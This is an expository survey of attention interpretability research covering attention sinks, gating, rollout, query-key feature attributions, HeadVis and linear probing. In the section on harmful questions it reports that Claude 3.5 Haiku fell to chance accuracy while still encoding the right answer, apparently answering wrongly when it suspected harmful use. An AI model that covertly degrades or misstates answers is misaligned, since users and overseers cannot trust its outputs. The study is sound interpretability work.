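### What all the heads of one model attend to

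In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured where attention went in all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, an older open model, as it processed 2,048-token passages from four novels. About 60% of the attention went to sinks, and the table shows how the rest was divided.

| Attended position | Share of attention outside sinks |
|---|---|
| The current token or one of the 64 before it | 52.5% |
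| Content words further back | 18.4% |
| Function words, such as "the", further back | 17.3% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting and matching quotation marks | 5.8% |
| Tokens that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one | 3.4% |
| Earlier occurrences of the current token, and the tokens before them | 2.5% |

Distant content words received only about 7% of all attention, although answering a question about a long document usually depends on them. Very few heads specialised. Oskin divided attention into twelve finer categories, and in the median head the largest category received just 23% of the attention that did not go to sinks.

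Oskin also tested whether a head's attention helps to predict which token the model will favour next. Attention to nearby tokens barely improved the prediction, even though it made up half of all attention outside sinks. The most useful heads were 16, mostly in layers 15 to 22, that attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token. A simple rule that copied the token after that occurrence agreed with the model more often than any rule he built without attention.

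Nearby attention may still help build encodings that later layers need, but the amount of attention is a poor guide to its role in choosing the next token. If a few heads do most of the long-distance selection, an average over all 1,024 heads can easily hide a change in them.

Oskin's count labels each weight by the token at the attended position. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) object to this in *LLMs Explain’t* because the vector at a position may no longer represent its original token in later layers. They followed the vectors through a model and found that their similarity to the original token vectors had dropped substantially by the middle layers. They also shuffled the token vectors, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores, and the resulting heat maps still looked linguistically meaningful.

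Neither result shows that information about the original token has disappeared. A layer can transform a vector until it no longer resembles the original while keeping the token identifiable. A trained probe would be a better test of whether that information remains. It is also unsurprising that the maps kept their structure if many heads attend partly by position.

Attention weights can understate how much a model uses a distractor. Suppose an early layer copies information from a distracting sentence to the full stop at its end. A later head can then pick up that information by attending to the full stop, while the measured attention to the distracting words stays low.

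### Attention sinks

The 60% that Oskin set aside is the largest obstacle to interpreting attention weights as selection. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies of sinks. It reports that in Llama and other common language models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads. In vision transformers, which process images as a grid of patches, the sinks include background patches.

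The percentages depend on how a researcher defines a sink. Oskin's definition includes newlines, the first 64 positions, and any other token that receives more than 5% of the attention in a passage. Su and colleagues describe a rule that compares the attention a token receives with the average for all tokens, and mention a threshold of 1,000 times that average. At that threshold, a text of fewer than 1,000 tokens cannot contain a sink, because even a token that received all the attention would fall short.

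Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, worked out how the first position becomes a sink in the Llama models. Because of the causal mask, the first position can attend only to itself, so its heads pass on a single value vector. Every later position averages several vectors that point in different directions, and this makes the result shorter. If all the value vectors have length 1, and the dot product of any two is $c$ on average, the expected squared length of a head's output is

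$$c + (1 - c)\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}^2$$

At the first position, the single weight is 1, so the squared length is 1. With ten equally weighted tokens and $c = 0.5$, the squared length is 0.55. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the measured length of the attention output fell from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 at position 64. The MLPs in the first two layers amplify this difference. They make the vector at the first position very long and point it in almost the same direction for any text, and heads in later layers can reliably attend to it.

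Many models also add a special start token to every text, and Peng and colleagues tested what happens without it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the proportion of heads that gave the first position a weight above 0.3 fell only from 94% to 89%. In Mistral-7B it collapsed from 87% to 2%, yet the model's prediction error on short texts fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. Most heads had moved a large part of their attention without any harm to the predictions. (The measurement covers only the first position, so other tokens may have become sinks instead.)

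Researchers have proposed two main explanations of what sinks do. In the "do nothing" account, a head with nothing useful to add attends to a sink whose transformed value is close to zero, as in the task that Ran-Milo analysed. Oskin's results fit this account. In the two layers he tested, spreading a head's sink weight over the last 64 tokens harmed predictions more than switching the head off. In the "broadcast" account, the sink has a substantial value, and the head adds it to many positions.

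On a heat map, both kinds of sink look the same. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, tell them apart by the size of the sink's value and the rank of the head's output. Suppose a head puts at least $1 - \epsilon$ of its weight on a sink with transformed value $t_s$, and its total output has a length of at most $\delta$. The other tokens share a weight of at most $\epsilon$, so they can cancel only a little of what the sink adds. If no transformed value is longer than $t_{\max}$, then

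$$\lVert t_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon\, t_{\max}}{1 - \epsilon}$$

For example, suppose the sink gets 95% of the weight, the output has length at most 0.1, and every transformed value has length at most 1. Then the sink's transformed value has length at most 0.16. A head that attends this strongly to one token can therefore produce almost no output only if that token's transformed value is small.

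With a broadcast sink, the sink token's value vector has an ordinary length, and the head adds nearly the same vector at every position. If we stack these outputs into a matrix, every row is roughly a multiple of one vector, so its rank is close to one. A head that selected different content for different positions would usually produce a higher rank.

Fesser and colleagues tested this only in vision transformers and in small models trained on artificial tasks. In DINOv2, a large vision transformer, the sinks fell into two groups. Sinks in the first group, mostly in the early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Those in the second group, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and outputs with a rank close to one.

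Setting the sinks' small values to zero had little effect on the final image representations, while zeroing the larger ones changed them substantially. But replacing a broadcast sink's value with the one from a different image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary value. Much of what these heads broadcast therefore seems to be the same for every image.

We do not know how common each kind is in language models, which usually have a causal mask that vision transformers lack. There is indirect evidence that some of their sinks have an effect. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) trained a classifier to recognise false answers from how much attention each head's strongest sinks received. They used four language models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The classifier relied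 mostly on sinks with long value vectors, which can add a lot to a head's output. Binkowski and colleagues caution that this is a correlation, and they did not test whether these sinks broadcast the same vector to many positions.

### Giving heads another way to do nothing

If heads use sinks because they have no other way to pass on nothing, they should need them less once they can switch themselves off. Qiu and colleagues tried this in 2025 with *gated attention*, which multiplies each component of a head's output by a number between 0 and 1. The model computes these numbers, the gate $g_i$, from the vector at the current position:

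$$\tilde{o}_i = W_O\Big(g_i \odot \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j\Big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means componentwise multiplication. If every number in $g_i$ is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, whatever its attention weights are. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, report that this gate cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and that the production model Qwen3-Next uses it.

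*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) gives more details of Qiu and colleagues' experiment. The model had 15 billion parameters, and in one layer the first token had taken 83% of the attention. When all heads shared the same gate, the first token still received 30.1%. This supports the "do nothing" account, because a shared gate cannot switch off one head and leave another on.

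Gating does not work in every model. Rizwan and colleagues added a gate to a model with about a million parameters and did not reproduce the drop, which suggests that the effect depends on scale. In a vision transformer that Fesser and colleagues trained, gating reduced the number of "do nothing" sinks per image from 0.25 to zero, but broadcast sinks increased from 0.09 to 3.80. A gate gives a head another way to contribute nothing, but it does not replace whatever broadcast sinks do for the model.

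Gating also changes what an attention weight means. In a gated head, a token with a weight of 0.9 and a long transformed value vector may contribute nothing if the gate is closed. The gate can also keep some components of a token's value and suppress others. Researchers comparing attention maps from gated and ungated models therefore need to record the gate values as well.

### Correcting the weights

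The simplest correction is to leave out the sinks and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one. This makes it easier to see how a head divides its attention among ordinary tokens, but it hides how much attention those tokens received in total. Suppose one head puts 0.95 on a sink, 0.04 on the target and 0.01 on a distractor, while another puts 0.10, 0.72 and 0.18 on the same tokens. After rescaling, both give 0.8 to the target and 0.2 to the distractor, even though the second head's original weights on both were 18 times larger. Oskin therefore reports separately how often each head puts at least 90% of its weight on sinks.

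The rule for excluding sinks can also remove real selection. If a head puts most of its weight on the one name that answers a question, dropping heavily attended tokens may discard that name. Excluding broadcast sinks causes a different problem, because it ignores part of what the head adds to the residual stream. Whether a token is a harmless sink depends on its value vector, which the attention weights do not show.

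Kobayashi and colleagues' correction accounts for the value by measuring the length of each token's contribution, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} W_O v_j \rVert$. A sink with a tiny value then measures close to zero, so no threshold is needed to exclude it, while a broadcast sink is still counted. For a gated head, the formula has to include the gate: $\lVert \alpha_{ij} W_O (g_i \odot v_j) \rVert$.

Length doesn't capture direction, however. If two tokens contribute (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each contribution has length 1, but they sum to zero. The measure also leaves out the readout and any influence a token has on how heads distribute their weight.

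Neither correction follows information from layer to layer. A common way to do this, called attention rollout, treats each layer's attention weights as the proportions in which it mixes the positions. To allow for the residual stream, which also carries each position's own vector forward, one usually averages the table of weights $A$ with the identity matrix $I$, then multiplies the results for all layers:

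$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_L + I)\cdots\tfrac{1}{2}(A_2 + I)\,\tfrac{1}{2}(A_1 + I)$$

Here $A_1$ is the first layer's table, usually averaged over its heads, and $A_L$ is the last layer's. Each row of $R$ estimates how much of a final vector comes from each input token.

Consider a target word, a full stop after it and a final position where the model will answer. In layer 1, the full stop gives a weight of 0.6 to the target and 0.4 to itself, and the final position attends only to itself. In layer 2, the final position gives 0.5 to the full stop, 0.1 to the target and 0.4 to itself. Judging by layer 2 alone, the full stop matters five times as much as the target. Rollout counts both routes from the target:

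$$\underbrace{0.05}_{\text{directly}} + \underbrace{0.25 \times 0.3}_{\text{through the full stop}} = 0.125$$

The full stop's own share is 0.175, so the difference is much smaller than it first appeared. This partly answers Abdelhalim and colleagues' objection, because it no longer relies on each position holding only its original token.

But rollout assumes that the contents of different positions mix in proportion to the attention weights. It leaves out the values, the MLPs and the possibility that contributions cancel out, and it assumes that the residual stream and the attention heads always contribute equally. Neither rollout nor the length of a contribution captures a token's influence on the attention weights of later heads.

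Sinks distort the result even more than they distort a single layer. In a model with a causal mask, the first position attends only to itself, so any share that reaches it can never leave. If every other position gave 60% of its attention to the first token in every layer, each layer would move 30% of the remaining share there, after averaging with the identity matrix. After 32 layers, the share left for all other tokens would be

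$$0.7^{32} \approx 0.00001$$

According to rollout, the model would have drawn almost everything from its first token, even if that token's value was zero in every head.

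## Explaining why a head attends to a token

Attention weights show where a head attended but not why, and Ameisen and colleagues' circuit tracing took the weights as given. To find out why a head attended to a token, researchers split the attention score into parts. If they know what information the vectors at the query and key positions contain, they can calculate how much each piece added to the score.

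### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Researchers describe the contents of a residual stream vector in terms of *features*, which are directions that correspond to recognisable properties, such as being the name of an aunt or uncle. They find features by training a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

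$$h_i = \sum_a f_a(i)\,u_a + b + e_i$$

Here $u_a$ is the direction of feature $a$, and $f_a(i)$ is the feature's activation at position $i$, which is zero for most features. The vector $b$ is the same at every position, and the error $e_i$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

Substituting this sum for both vectors in the formula for the attention score gives

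$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,c} f_a(i)\,f_c(j)\,G_{ac} + (\text{terms with } b \text{ or } e), \qquad G_{ac} = \frac{u_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, u_c}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Each term in the sum pairs a feature at the query with a feature at the key. The strength of the pair, $G_{ac}$, comes from the model's weights alone, as *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out. The text determines only how active the two features are.

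As an invented example, suppose the feature "a multiple-choice answer comes next" has an activation of 2 at the last position, and "correct answer" has an activation of 3 at one of the options. If $G_{ac}$ is 0.5, this pair adds $2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 3$ to the option's score. Other things being equal, the option then gets about 20 times as much weight as an option without the "correct answer" feature, because $e^3 \approx 20$.

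The terms with $b$ also affect the score. A query feature paired with the key's constant vector adds the same amount to every position's score, so the softmax cancels it. A key feature paired with the query's constant vector makes the head attend more to some tokens than others, whatever the query. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) makes a similar split using average queries and keys, then breaks down the part that depends on both tokens. In its example, one pair of features interacted much more strongly than any other.

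None of these terms involves the value or output matrices. An experimenter can therefore remove a feature from the vector a head uses to compute its key for a position, but leave it in the vector the head uses to compute its value. The head's value vector for that position stays the same, and only the attention the position receives changes.

### Editing queries and keys in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They call the terms of the expanded score *query-key attributions*.

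They first needed to know which heads mattered for a given step. For this they used *head loadings*, which measure how much each head does to turn a source feature $s$ at position $j$ into a target feature $t$ at position $i$ in the next layer:

$$f_s(j)\, f_t(i)\, \alpha_{ij}\, \big(u_t^\top W_O W_V\, u_s\big)$$

The loading measures the head's effect given its attention weight, and the query-key attributions explain why the head assigned that weight. Kamath and colleagues trained an autoencoder for every layer so that each step crosses only one layer of heads, because the number of possible routes through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers a step crosses.

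Their first example is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The heads that carried "Sally" forward gave it high attention scores because their queries matched it both as a name and as the name of an aunt or uncle. The second match depends on earlier heads having recorded at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt". This is K-composition, as in Elhage and colleagues' induction heads.

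Kamath and colleagues then reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only in the query-key part of the heads with high loadings. The model stopped copying the name and instead predicted generic names for an aunt. Since the edit didn't change the heads' value-output part, "Sally" was still available to copy, so the failure came from selection.

This result required editing roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. Freezing the attention patterns of all the other heads cut the number of edits needed by more than half, probably because unedited heads otherwise compensate for the edits.

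A single attention score can also combine several independent matches. When "Aunt Mary Sue" replaced "Aunt Sally", the second "Mary" matched a feature for the token after "Mary". Separately, features for the names of aunts and uncles matched each other. The cross terms between these two matches were weak.

In the multiple-choice example, the model had to choose the year World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. A "correct answer" feature was active around 1945. The relevant heads tended to attend to tokens with this feature in any context, and more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues reduced the feature in the keys of option B and increased it in those of A or C. This changed which option the model chose, although the text of the options stayed the same.

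Selection and content are harder to separate in another example. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and its output signals that the property is plausible. Another group attends from the colour to "banana" when the two clash, and its output signals that the statement is discordant. They had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

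When Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow" with "red" only in these heads' queries, attention moved from the first group to the second and the answer changed to "No". The model had two ways to process the same token, and which one it used encoded the judgement. As in Shin and Matzinger's lookup tables, the attention weights contained part of the content.

### A correct answer that the heads do not select

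A pair of features can also lower an attention score. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a case in which such pairs make Claude 3.5 Haiku give wrong answers. The model answered all 129 two-option test questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, when a statement before the question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer.

In 93% of cases, the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one, which suggests that the model still represented which answer was right. But the heads that normally select the answer now gave the two options similar attention, and often slightly more to the wrong one. This is evidence against the explanation that the heads selected the right answer and a later layer reversed the choice.

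The main cause was a query feature that is active when the model refuses a request and offers an alternative. It interacted negatively with key features that respond to harmful content. At one of these heads, the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The refusal feature had no significant interaction with "correct answer" itself.

Anthropic then reduced the refusal feature only in the queries of some middle-layer heads, and accuracy rose to 93%. This is good evidence of a selection fault, because the right answer was encoded in most cases and changing the queries was enough to recover it.

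Edits to the keys gave less consistent results. Increasing the harm feature on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, but reducing it on the right option did not reliably help. Anthropic suggests that the model may spread its assessment of harm over many features and layers, so removing one feature leaves much of it in place.

### Finding the relevant directions by contrast

Sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train, and the features they find may not be the ones a head uses. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) works directly with a head's queries and keys instead. The researcher chooses a property, such as an item's category, and the method finds the directions in which queries and keys match on it.

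For each query $q$, they take a key $k^+$ that matches it on the property and a key $k^-$ that does not, with everything else held constant. They multiply every component of the query by every component of each key, which gives two square tables, and average each table over many examples. Then they subtract:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^\top\big]$$

Anything unrelated to the property appears equally in both averages and cancels. Singular value decomposition then breaks $\Delta C$ into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys. The number of pairs needed to account for 99% of $\Delta C$ (measured by the sum of its squared entries) is an estimate of how many dimensions the head uses for the property.

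To check the method, Lee and colleagues trained single heads on a task whose structure they knew. Each of 16 positions contained two codes and a label. The query contained the codes of one position, and the head had to return that position's label. The method recovered the correct number of dimensions for both codes as long as the head's keys had at least as many dimensions as the two codes combined. With fewer, the head represented the codes in shared directions, and the method could no longer separate them properly.

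They also swapped the codes in the key at the target position with those in the key at another position. Swapping both codes moved all the attention to the other position, while swapping random directions had much less effect.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has heads that pick out the items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, including fruits and animals, needed only one dimension. Swapping these five dimensions between two items, such as a fruit and an animal, moved attention from one to the other, but not all of it, so other features must also affect the scores.

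In another test, the model read a list of nine objects, each in its own box, and had to say which box held a given object. A model can find the box by the object's identity or by its place in the list. In the heads that attended to the right box, place usually took up 2 or 3 dimensions and identity took up 9 or 10. Swapping either one moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random directions had almost no effect. Lee and colleagues also ran the category and box experiments on Qwen3-4B.

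We can use the same directions to divide an attention score into parts. Lee and colleagues split the query into a part for place, a part for identity and a remainder, then multiplied each by the keys. In one example, the place part and the identity part each favoured a different wrong box. The softmax can hide such errors, because the correct box may still receive most of the weight.

These interventions measured only attention, without checking the model's answers. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) measured both in Gemma-9B, a Google model, on a similar task with boxes and objects. Changing the queries to match a different box and object redirected attention and switched the answer in 47% of cases. Making the same change to both the queries and the keys cancelled the effects, and only 12% of answers switched, close to the result for a random change.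 This is expected if the score depends on whether the query and key match. But changing only the keys of the boxes moved attention without affecting the answer, so measuring only attention would have overstated the effect.

Contrastive covariances need no training, but the researcher has to know which property to look for. A property that people find natural may not be the unit the model uses. For example, in the simple task, heads with enough capacity split each code into independent parts.

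### The same head in many texts

An explanation based on one prompt may describe only a small part of what a head does. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool that shows where a head attends across a large collection of texts and calculates query-key attributions for any pair of tokens. They used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

One head attends from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream". It does so because a query feature for the sound at the end of the line matches a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The value-output part only copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would, so all of this head's flexibility is in which token it selects.

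Another head was known to measure line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. HeadVis showed that it also connects the pieces of long words and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". The attributions for years suggested a simple rule covering 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that attributions for individual examples had not revealed.

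They also returned to a head that selects multiple-choice answers. The texts that activated it most contained no multiple-choice questions. The head seems to pick out whatever the model has marked as relevant to what it is about to write, such as a sentiment label or the name of the next speaker in a dialogue. The features for these marks are almost at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Information that the model encodes separately can therefore have nearly the same effect on which tokens a head attends to.

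A possible objection to the "correct answer" account comes from the LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, which tested Llama 3 models with the question placed after the options. The causal mask then prevents the options from carrying any sign of which one is correct, yet Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct still answered 91.8% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 98.6% when the question came first. Nearly the same heads contributed most to the answer in both orders, so the post concludes that "correct answer" features cannot be the main mechanism.

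But if a head can respond to many kinds of mark, the same heads could use different features in the two orders. According to the post, its list of heads cannot rule this out. Query-key attributions for both orders in the same model would test this more directly.

Luger and colleagues' last example shows that the attended token can be misleading. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attends from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. The attributions identified a Zambia feature at "a", which an earlier head had copied there from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

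The head seems to detect places that don't belong together. In 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign, it attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others 98% of the time. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its cities are somewhat similar (a cosine similarity of 0.17, where 1 means the same direction). The head's query and key matrices reverse this to −0.47. But many of the texts that activate the head do not fit the pattern, and Luger and colleagues think they have found only part of what it does.

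### Competition, position and error

Query-key attributions explain a token's attention score, but its attention weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. A head could attend to token A whenever A is present and otherwise to token B by giving A a higher score. Someone who studied only B's score would not discover this rule. Kamath and colleagues can compute attributions for every position, including negative ones, but they have no automatic way to find which attributions explain why a head did not attend somewhere.

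Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, found this kind of competition in GPT-2 small. One feature of a head's output activates when "com" follows "://", as in a web address. If "twitter" also appears, it draws attention away from "://" and weakens the feature, even if the score for "://" stays the same. They also tested first-layer heads by adding up to four copies of a competing word to the start of a text, and the output features grew weaker with more copies. Someone who looked only at texts that activate a feature would easily miss competing words, because the feature is weak or inactive when those words are present.

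Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, offer a partial remedy. They split a score according to which earlier heads and MLPs wrote to the attended position, so they need no autoencoder. They then measure how much each component's share of the score varies between positions. On a well-studied task in GPT-2 small, their method recovered all three known kinds of connection between heads. But the measure counts every position equally, including those whose scores are too low to affect the weights.

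Kamath and colleagues' examples also leave out the effect of position. Many models rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on where the tokens are, so the strength of a feature pair changes with the distance between the tokens. If a text mentions several people with titles, for instance, the feature pairs in these examples do not explain why "Sally" should attend to the nearest title.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, include the rotation. They split the weight matrices of a small four-layer model into simple pieces and calculated how strongly each query piece interacts with each key piece at different distances:

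$$s_{ij} = \frac{h_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{i-j}\, W_K\, h_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The matrix $R_{i-j}$ is the rotation for the distance $i-j$ between the two tokens. In several heads of the same layer, one query piece and one key piece interacted strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at longer ones. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. Explaining any one of these heads alone would not have revealed that they share a mechanism.

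Finally, the autoencoder's error can hide part of the explanation. In Anthropic's study of harmful questions, error terms interacted with the refusal feature in ways the researchers could not fully describe. In the World War II example, Kamath and colleagues could explain why the heads selected 1945, and could partly trace the "correct answer" feature to features for 1945 and the end of the war. But error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens, so they could not work out how the model combined information from the question with the option.

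## Probing for information that is encoded but not used

In Anthropic's test with harmful questions, the "correct answer" feature stayed active on the right option even though the heads no longer selected it. Researchers could see this only because the autoencoder had learned a feature for correct answers. With a probe, a researcher can choose any piece of information, label examples of it, and train a small classifier to read it from the model's vectors. If the probe finds the right answer on inputs that the model gets wrong, the model seems to have encoded the answer without using it. Researchers have reported many such cases since 2024, but not all of these cases show a failure of selection.

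### How a linear probe works

Suppose we want to know whether the vector at the end of a prompt carries the name of the person who has the key. We run the model on several thousand prompts, save the vector $h$ from one layer each time, and label it with the right name. A linear probe has a weight vector $w_c$ and a number $b_c$ for each possible name $c$, and gives that name the probability

$$p(c \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_c \cdot h + b_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{w_{c'} \cdot h + b_{c'}}}$$

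Training adjusts these weights to make the correct labels more probable, without changing the language model. We then test the probe on new prompts. Guessing among four equally common names gives 25% accuracy, so 90% accuracy means that flat boundaries separate most of the vectors by name.

However, the probe has its own weights, and this procedure doesn't check whether the model's later layers respond to the same directions as the probe. Probe accuracy therefore measures whether information is available in a vector. *What do your logits know?* (2026) distinguishes this from whether the model uses the information.

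### Checks on probe accuracy

A probe can memorise its training examples, so it has to be tested on examples that are independent of them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) keeps all the vectors from one reasoning chain on the same side of the split, because those vectors are strongly correlated. Choosing a layer also requires separate data, because the best test result from, say, 30 layers is partly due to luck. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, split the 600 prompts in each run into three parts for training the probe, choosing the layer and testing the result.

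A powerful probe that is accurate on new data may still have learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the vector. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe has to memorise them word by word. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

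"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, an older network that produces a vector for each word in context. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on a control task with random labels. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored about the same on the real task, 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The main reason to prefer simple probes is that when a probe can learn almost any labelling, its success is weak evidence about what the vectors encode.

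A weakness of control tasks is that selectivity depends on the vectors as well as the probe. Control tasks assume that the vectors contain nothing helpful for the random labels, so the probe alone accounts for its score. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that the probe should then score equally well on any vectors. In Hewitt and Liang's own results, the linear probe's control accuracy fell from about 71% on ELMo's first layer to about 65% on its second, probably because individual words are harder to identify there.

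### Erasing what the probe reads

None of these checks shows whether the model uses the information. We can test that by erasing the information from the vector and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

In this invented example, the vector at the end of a prompt has two numbers. The first is 2 if Anna has the key and −2 if Ben has it. The second is 1 if the statement about the key comes first in the prompt and −1 if it comes second. The readout multiplies the first number by 1.5, does not use the second, and outputs "Anna" if the result is positive.

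| Who has the key | Place of the statement | Vector | Readout | Vector after erasing place | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | first | (2, 1) | 3 | (2, 0) | 3 |
| Anna | second | (2, −1) | 3 | (2, 0) | 3 |
| Ben | first | (−2, 1) | −3 | (−2, 0) | −3 |
| Ben | second | (−2, −1) | −3 | (−2, 0) | −3 |

A linear probe can read the place from the second number with 100% accuracy. Erasing that number lowers the probe's accuracy to chance but changes none of the model's answers, so the model encodes the place without using it for this task.

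Erasure can also mislead. Suppose the experimenter collected only prompts in which Anna's statement comes first and Ben's comes second. The vectors are then (2, 1) and (−2, −1), and a probe for place will typically learn the direction (2, 1), which mixes place with name. Erasing that direction turns both vectors into (0, 0) and destroys the answer, so the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model relies on place.

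Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this test to BERT. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's final vectors, removed the directions it used from those vectors, and repeated this until new classifiers did barely better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words, compared with about 94% accuracy before any erasure. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

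| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Words correct after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could identify the starts of phrases with accuracy well above the baseline, but erasing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not significantly correlate with how much erasing a property affected performance.

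In this test, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. The same information can therefore be unused in one task and slightly useful in another. These figures come only from erasing the information in the final vectors, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used phrase boundaries. The method removes only what a linear classifier can find, so a later layer might still read the information nonlinearly.

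### "Know but don't tell"

Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) reported the first clear case in long prompts in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*. In one task, the model received 100 pairs of random identifiers and had to give the partner of one identifier. In the other, it received 30 documents and had to answer a question using the only document that contained the answer. They placed the target pair or document at 11 positions, from the beginning to the end of the list.

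For every layer, they trained a linear probe on the vector at the prompt's last token to predict which of the 11 positions held the target. Random guessing would be right 9% of the time. The test prompts shared no pairs or documents with the training prompts. The main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

In the task with pairs, the probe on at least one layer always located the target almost perfectly, even when the model gave a wrong answer or replied that the information was missing. In both tasks, the best probe was more accurate than the model's answers at every position. Lu and colleagues called this "know but don't tell".

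The probes located targets in the middle of the prompt at later layers than targets elsewhere, and in the document task their accuracy fell again after its peak. With 35 to 50 documents, the model tended to answer less accurately when the target was in a position that the probes located at a later layer. If the information appears late, the model may have too few layers left to use it, although a third factor, such as weak attention to the middle of a prompt, could cause both the delay and the errors.

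The comparison favours the probe, because it chooses among 11 positions while the model has to produce the answer. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that encoding where a document is differs from being able to use its content. Their averages also combine prompts the model answered correctly with prompts it got wrong. This hardly matters in the task with pairs, where the probe is almost perfect and so must be right on nearly all the model's errors too. In the document task, the probe's higher average does not show that it succeeded on the prompts where the model failed.

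### Probing only the errors

Later studies closed both gaps by having the probe predict the answer itself and by scoring it only on the model's errors. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) used prompts that set one key to "apple" and another to "banana", with filler after each, then asked for the first key's value. The filler repeated the wrong value to distract the model. With 256 tokens of filler, a probe on the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B identified the right value in 74% of the cases where the model chose a wrong one. Guessing among the roughly 50 candidates would be right 2% of the time. With 512 tokens, the probe's accuracy dropped to 39%, so the information itself became harder to read as the filler grew longer.

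Restating the correct value every 128 tokens raised the same model's score from 0 to 399 out of 400 at a distance of 1,024 tokens. But this gives the model new, nearby copies of the value, which would help whether it had failed to encode the distant statement properly or failed to select it.

Ravulapalli and colleagues studied 16 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt paired eight entities with eight tasks, added 64 random tokens, and asked for one entity's task. In the 14 models that made enough errors to measure, the probe named the right task on 32% of errors on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight. This is well above chance, but the probe still missed the right task on most errors. Results varied widely across models, from no better than guessing to 65% in one model.

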